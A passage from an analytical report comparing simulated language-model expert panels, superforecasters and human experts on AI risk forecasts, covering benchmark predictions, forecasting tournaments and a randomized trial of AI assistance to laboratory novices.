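Lorenz and Fritz's panels also gave probabilities close to the humans' but different quantities. The table shows the median answers for an AI model that can solve the hardest test task. The last column is the product of the other two.

| | Attackers | Attempts per attacker per year | Attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
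| GPT-5.1 panel | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 panel | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

Changing only the language model changes the estimated number of attacks by a factor of about 19. Both panels mentioned the same limits on attackers, such as law enforcement and a crowded market, so an analyst could not tell from their reasons which estimate to believe.

Even close agreement with humans is weak evidence of accuracy. On the five hacking puzzles from SaferAI's pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates were 5 points from Group A's on average, much closer than the two human groups were to each other. In earlier tests, SaferAI's own simulated experts resembled the more conservative human experts. If one simulated panel matches the worried experts and another matches the sceptical ones, both agree with experts, but at least one is wrong. Language models also learn from what experts write, so they may repeat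 experts' mistakes.

The estimates diverged further from the humans' when Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study in which specialists had judged how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050, under strong warming, the simulated panels' medians were about 65 millimetres, while the human median was 120. Lorenz and Fritz then gave the GPT-5.1 panel observations made after the original study, and its medians fell by 11% to 28%. A panel can therefore respond to new evidence, but this test doesn't show whether it responds by the right amount.

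### Five personas, one model

A human panel's average is useful partly because its members make different mistakes. Personas, which are meant to provide this variety, add little of it. On the ransomware questions, first estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same language model, and by 4.8 points between models given the same persona. After the mediator's feedback, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models was still 4.4 points.

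Lorenz and Fritz also replaced their five specialists with five identical superforecaster personas. On the hacking puzzles, this changed the panels' average estimates by only 2 to 3 points.

If the errors of any two panelists have a correlation of 0.9, averaging five panelists' answers reduces the typical error by about 4%, compared with 55% if their errors were uncorrelated. Averaging a thousand would reduce it by only about 5%. The answers of such a panel would have a narrow spread, so its estimate would look very certain, even though the panel provided little more information than a single panelist.

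A persona may also change a model's answer without changing its reasoning. According to Forecasting Research Institute researchers cited in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an AI forecaster raises its estimates on all AI questions when asked to adopt the view that AI will advance very fast, but it doesn't really work out what that view implies.

It is better to build the panel from several companies' models and to report their first-round estimates separately. Lorenz and Fritz consider the first-round spread and the disagreement between models to be better signs of uncertainty than the final spread. Models from different companies still learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people.

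### Forecasts that resolve

Language models have a much better record on questions whose answers become known. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters on yes-or-no questions drawn from prediction markets and from data series such as share prices. Earlier in 2026, superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points, and the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that the gap would close around November.

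By July, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its objections are reasonable. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, working largely alone, and the institute has to adjust statistically because newer AI systems answered different questions. On market questions, forecasters also see the current market price, which a panel on AI risk would not have. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier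 Line* that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than repeating the price, and that none, including the superforecasters' median, demonstrably did better.

Tournaments in which people and AI systems answer the same new questions avoid the problem of the old baseline. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead in summer 2026 was 0.26 points, a negligible difference. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding more bots is no substitute for choosing good ones. In September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats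 some of the best human forecasters*.

The best AI systems now forecast near-term events about as well as the best human forecasters. This makes it more plausible that a language model can weigh evidence about risk sensibly, but it supports the simulated panels only indirectly. The top forecasting systems search for current information and often combine several companies' models, whereas the panels tested by SaferAI and by Lorenz and Fritz ran on one model at a time.

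The questions in a risk model also differ from those in ForecastBench, which has tested only yes-or-no questions, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out. The simulated panels were least reliable on quantities. Nearly all the questions in a risk model are conditional, such as how often a criminal group would succeed if it had a certain AI model. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

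They are also testing forecasts of cause and effect in a computer strategy game. The researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see what the change does. Nobody can do this with a cyberattack, but the game could at least show whether a system that is good at predicting events is also good at predicting the effects of actions.

Matching superforecasters would not show that a language model is accurate on quantities that never resolve, because nobody knows how accurate superforecasters are on them. A simulated panel does have the advantage that a language model can answer thousands of test questions, while human experts get tired after ten or twenty. But there are few suitable questions, such as those about the results of uplift studies published after the model's training ended.

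## How judgements about AI have fared against outcomes

Most expert judgements about AI risk will never be scored against outcomes, but hundreds of people have made forecasts about AI that can now be checked. Most of them expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. But when researchers asked how much AI would help novices in a laboratory, a question more closely tied to harm, most people overestimated the help.

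### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, gave them incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

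On AI, both groups were too pessimistic about progress. The table shows the probability each gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
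| **Average** | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did, and the superforecasters expected 32 times as much. In both fields the superforecasters expected less change than the experts, which made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about climate technology.

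Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Someone who always expects little to happen would also do well on such questions, so a good overall score is poor evidence that a forecaster would foresee a real change.

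The experts were more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. But on the questions that had resolved, the correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

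This is a weak test, because participants' scores on 38 questions are noisy and could easily hide a real relationship. The experts forecast AI progress more accurately and also gave higher estimates of the danger from AI, but the tournament provides no evidence that their accuracy on progress makes their danger estimates more credible.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated benchmark scores in earlier forecasts, which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

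People who followed AI closely made more accurate forecasts for 2025. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts from 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
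|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% with a newly announced model | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, or 71.7% with the new model | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
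| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

They were also almost exactly right on a fifth benchmark, which tests machine learning research. Their largest benchmark error was on Cybench, the indicator SaferAI's panels had used. Judging by the reasons they gave, some hadn't extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test. The people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so here too short-term accuracy did not show whose long-term view was right.

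The Forecasting Research Institute has since built a more selective panel, known as LEAP, with more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, with members of the public for comparison.

AI had already passed several of LEAP's early forecasts by October 2026, when the writer and panel member Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's forecasts. The score was about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average for every group, but AI had reached 53% a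 year before that.

LEAP forecasters expected about 4% of work tasks to involve AI by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach a revenue rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion in July.

In April 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The time horizon was then 1.5 hours, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives median forecasts of 3 to 3.5 hours for the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, already within that range.

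Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The worst error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

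Todd chose which forecasts to review, and the timing of the review also matters. A forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low months before the deadline, but it can't prove too high until the deadline passes. Early reviews will therefore find more underestimates than overestimates. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may yet prove too high. The timing can't explain the misses on questions whose dates have already passed, such as those in the 2025 survey.

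Superforecasters may be correcting their tendency to underestimate AI. In the first LEAP survey, in summer 2025, they expected AI to have a smaller effect on society by 2040 than experts did. Nine months later, the superforecasters who answered again had raised their estimates about twice as much as the experts had. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

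### Many misses from one surprise

Benchmark scores, mathematical results and AI companies' revenue all depend on the pace of AI progress, so a long list of wrong forecasts about AI may reflect a single error about that pace. The same can happen when one surprise affects several test questions.

Suppose a panel gives each of 20 AI milestones a 10% chance of happening next year. The panel thinks there is a 10% chance of a year of fast progress, in which each milestone would have a 55% chance. In an ordinary year, each would have a 5% chance.

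> 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10%

Suppose the panel is right about all of this and the year turns out to be fast, so about 11 milestones happen when the panel expected two. The chance of seeing 11 or more was about 6%, because a fast year makes many milestones more likely at once. An analyst who treats the milestones as unrelated will calculate a chance of less than one in a million, and will wrongly conclude that the panel's probabilities were far too low.

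Adding questions about the same year would hardly help. In this example the correlation between any two milestones is 0.25, so 20 milestones provide about as much information about the panel's average probability as three or four unrelated questions, and a thousand would provide about as much as four.

In the 2022 tournament, the implied chance that all four AI outcomes would happen depends heavily on whether the outcomes were related. If they were unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000. If one burst of progress could produce all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability the superforecasters gave to the least likely outcome. The experts' probabilities imply a chance of about 1 in 500 if the outcomes were unrelated and up to 8.6% if they were related.

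Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. The experts beat the superforecasters on all four AI outcomes because they had expected faster progress. If progress had been slow, the superforecasters might have won on all four, so the four outcomes are closer to one independent test than to four.

Repeated misses in different years are better evidence of bias than misses in a single year. People who are surprised once may have been unlucky, but those who see the results and are then surprised in the same direction again are probably biased. The superforecasters' record from 2021 to early 2026 fits this pattern, though it consists of only a few rounds with different questions and partly different people.

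A good overall forecasting record doesn't rule out such a bias. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### Predicting a laboratory trial

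Benchmark forecasts cover only what a model can do, but an expert judging a dual-use indicator also has to predict what people could do with the model. This was the main point of disagreement in SaferAI's Cybench pilot. The best test of this judgement so far comes from biology.

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). Nobody knew whether such a model would enable novices to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

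The non-profit Active Site tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in summer 2025. Half could use the internet but not AI, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how. The main measure was the share of people who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

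Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. The table also includes the figures that Hong and colleagues assumed when deciding how many participants to recruit.

| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Hong and colleagues' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
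| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| **Result** | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Most people expected too much of the novices and far too much of AI.

Only nine people completed all three tasks, five without AI and four with it. If the true success rate without AI had been 12%, as the median forecaster expected, there would have been about a 9% chance of five or fewer successes, so bad luck could explain that forecast's error. Luck can't easily explain the error for the AI group, because even at the superforecasters' forecast of 16%, there was only about a 0.4% chance of four or fewer successes.

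AI may still have helped people in the trial. In the AI group, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the other group (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, more people in the AI group reached the step. When they pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people completed the core tasks, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them.

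Because of this uncertainty, the forecasters' score depends on whether their forecast is treated as an absolute or a relative increase. Their medians imply that AI would add 15 percentage points to the chance of success, making success 2.25 times as likely. The trial makes a gain of 15 points very unlikely, since a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −9 to +6 points. But it doesn't rule out that AI roughly doubled a very small chance of success.

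The virologists look better by this measure. Their medians were the furthest from both success rates, but those medians imply that AI would make success only 1.3 times as likely, which is closer to the pooled estimate than the superforecasters' factor of two. These ratios compare medians that may come from different people. The virologists' main error seems to have been in judging how well novices would do without AI. An analyst could have used their view of AI's effect and taken the baseline from another source.

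### Why superforecasters came closer

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so luck may partly explain them. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the three groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time. That is modest support for the ranking, from a single trial.

If the ranking is real, the most likely explanation is that people who do a task every day forget how hard it is for a beginner. Hong and colleagues also underestimated this difficulty, as their tasks proved considerably harder for novices than either expert consultation or pilot tests had suggested.

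Another possibility is that superforecasters usually expect smaller changes than experts do. This habit made them underestimate benchmark scores, but it would have helped them here because AI made so little difference. If so, they had no special insight into laboratory work and might do badly in a trial where AI helps a great deal.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between benchmarks and the trial. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models' answers often included incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading instructions.

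### How beliefs about risk moved

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

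A small revision could be reasonable, because the trial tested models from one summer on novices, and an outbreak also depends on who wants to cause one and what materials they can get. The forecasters did treat this kind of trial as relevant. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7% if a repeat in 2026 found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded.

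The forecasters didn't expect such results, however. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran only from 6% to 7.5%. The forecasters had all seen the same trial result and one another's forecasts, so this agreement is weak evidence that they are right. They may have moved from expecting too much of AI to relying too heavily on a result that depends on nine people.

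### Errors in opposite directions

Forecasters have tended to underestimate what AI models can do, but their record on the consequences is mixed. They underestimated companies' revenue and slightly underestimated how much people use AI at work. They overestimated public concern and how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. According to Todd, most of them correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

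Forecasts about the same subject can err in both directions, depending on what the question measures. The 2025 survey's median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which OpenAI did. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that people underestimated how much models could help non-experts. The trial suggests that a different group overestimated this help that summer. The two results needn't conflict, because the rating covered later models and a company can raise a rating without proof that novices succeed more often.

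Benchmarks that measure software work are disputed in a similar way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that influential forecasts based on these benchmarks greatly overestimate the length of task that AI can complete in real research. Naam bases this on data from OpenAI and Google, and says that from June to October 2026, the task length at which OpenAI's models succeeded 80% of the time grew far more slowly than those forecasts predicted. Forecasters can therefore overestimate what a test score means even when they underestimate the score itself.

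Opposite errors can cancel out and make an estimate look accurate. Suppose a panel gives a 25% chance that AI will pass a dangerous capability threshold next year, and thinks passing it would cause eight additional attacks. The panel therefore expects two additional attacks. In reality, AI is certain to pass the threshold, but this will cause only two additional attacks, which matches the panel's estimate. If the panel then learns that AI has passed the threshold and corrects only that error, its estimate rises to eight, which is four times too high.

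This could happen to panels on biological risk, because experts who expected AI to match top virologists only after 2030 made forecasts that were years too late. Anyone who corrects their estimates for this mistake also needs to check whether the assumed effect on novices was too large. None of the resolved forecasts was about harm caused by AI, so the last step, inferring how often people will do damage with AI from what they can do with it, remains untested.

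### Did structure help?

None of these studies compared its participants with similar people who answered the same questions without the structured procedure. Everyone in the 2022 tournament went through the same four stages, and the members of the public who did worse differed from the participants in many ways besides not following the procedure. In the laboratory study, everyone who answered the second survey had seen both the results and the other forecasts, so it is impossible to tell which made the estimates converge.

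Averaging is the exception, because the tournament's organisers could compare the median forecast with the individual forecasts behind it. The median did better by about one standard deviation, which is evidence for averaging but not for the discussions. The discussions also didn't bring the two sides closer to agreement.

A rough comparison between surveys gives no evidence that structuring the elicitation or selecting the forecasters improves accuracy. The 421 people who answered AI Digest's open survey forecast a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right. LEAP forecasters were asked later, and about a date a year further away, yet most gave figures below 32%. The open survey attracted people who already expected fast progress, so its accuracy on this question may only reflect that progress was fast that year.

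The organisers of the next laboratory trial could properly test the effect of discussion by randomly assigning half of the forecasters to discuss the trial before revising their answers, and the other half to revise theirs alone. One trial would give only a few related answers, so they would need to repeat the test over several trials, preferably including some in which AI helps a great deal and some in which it doesn't.
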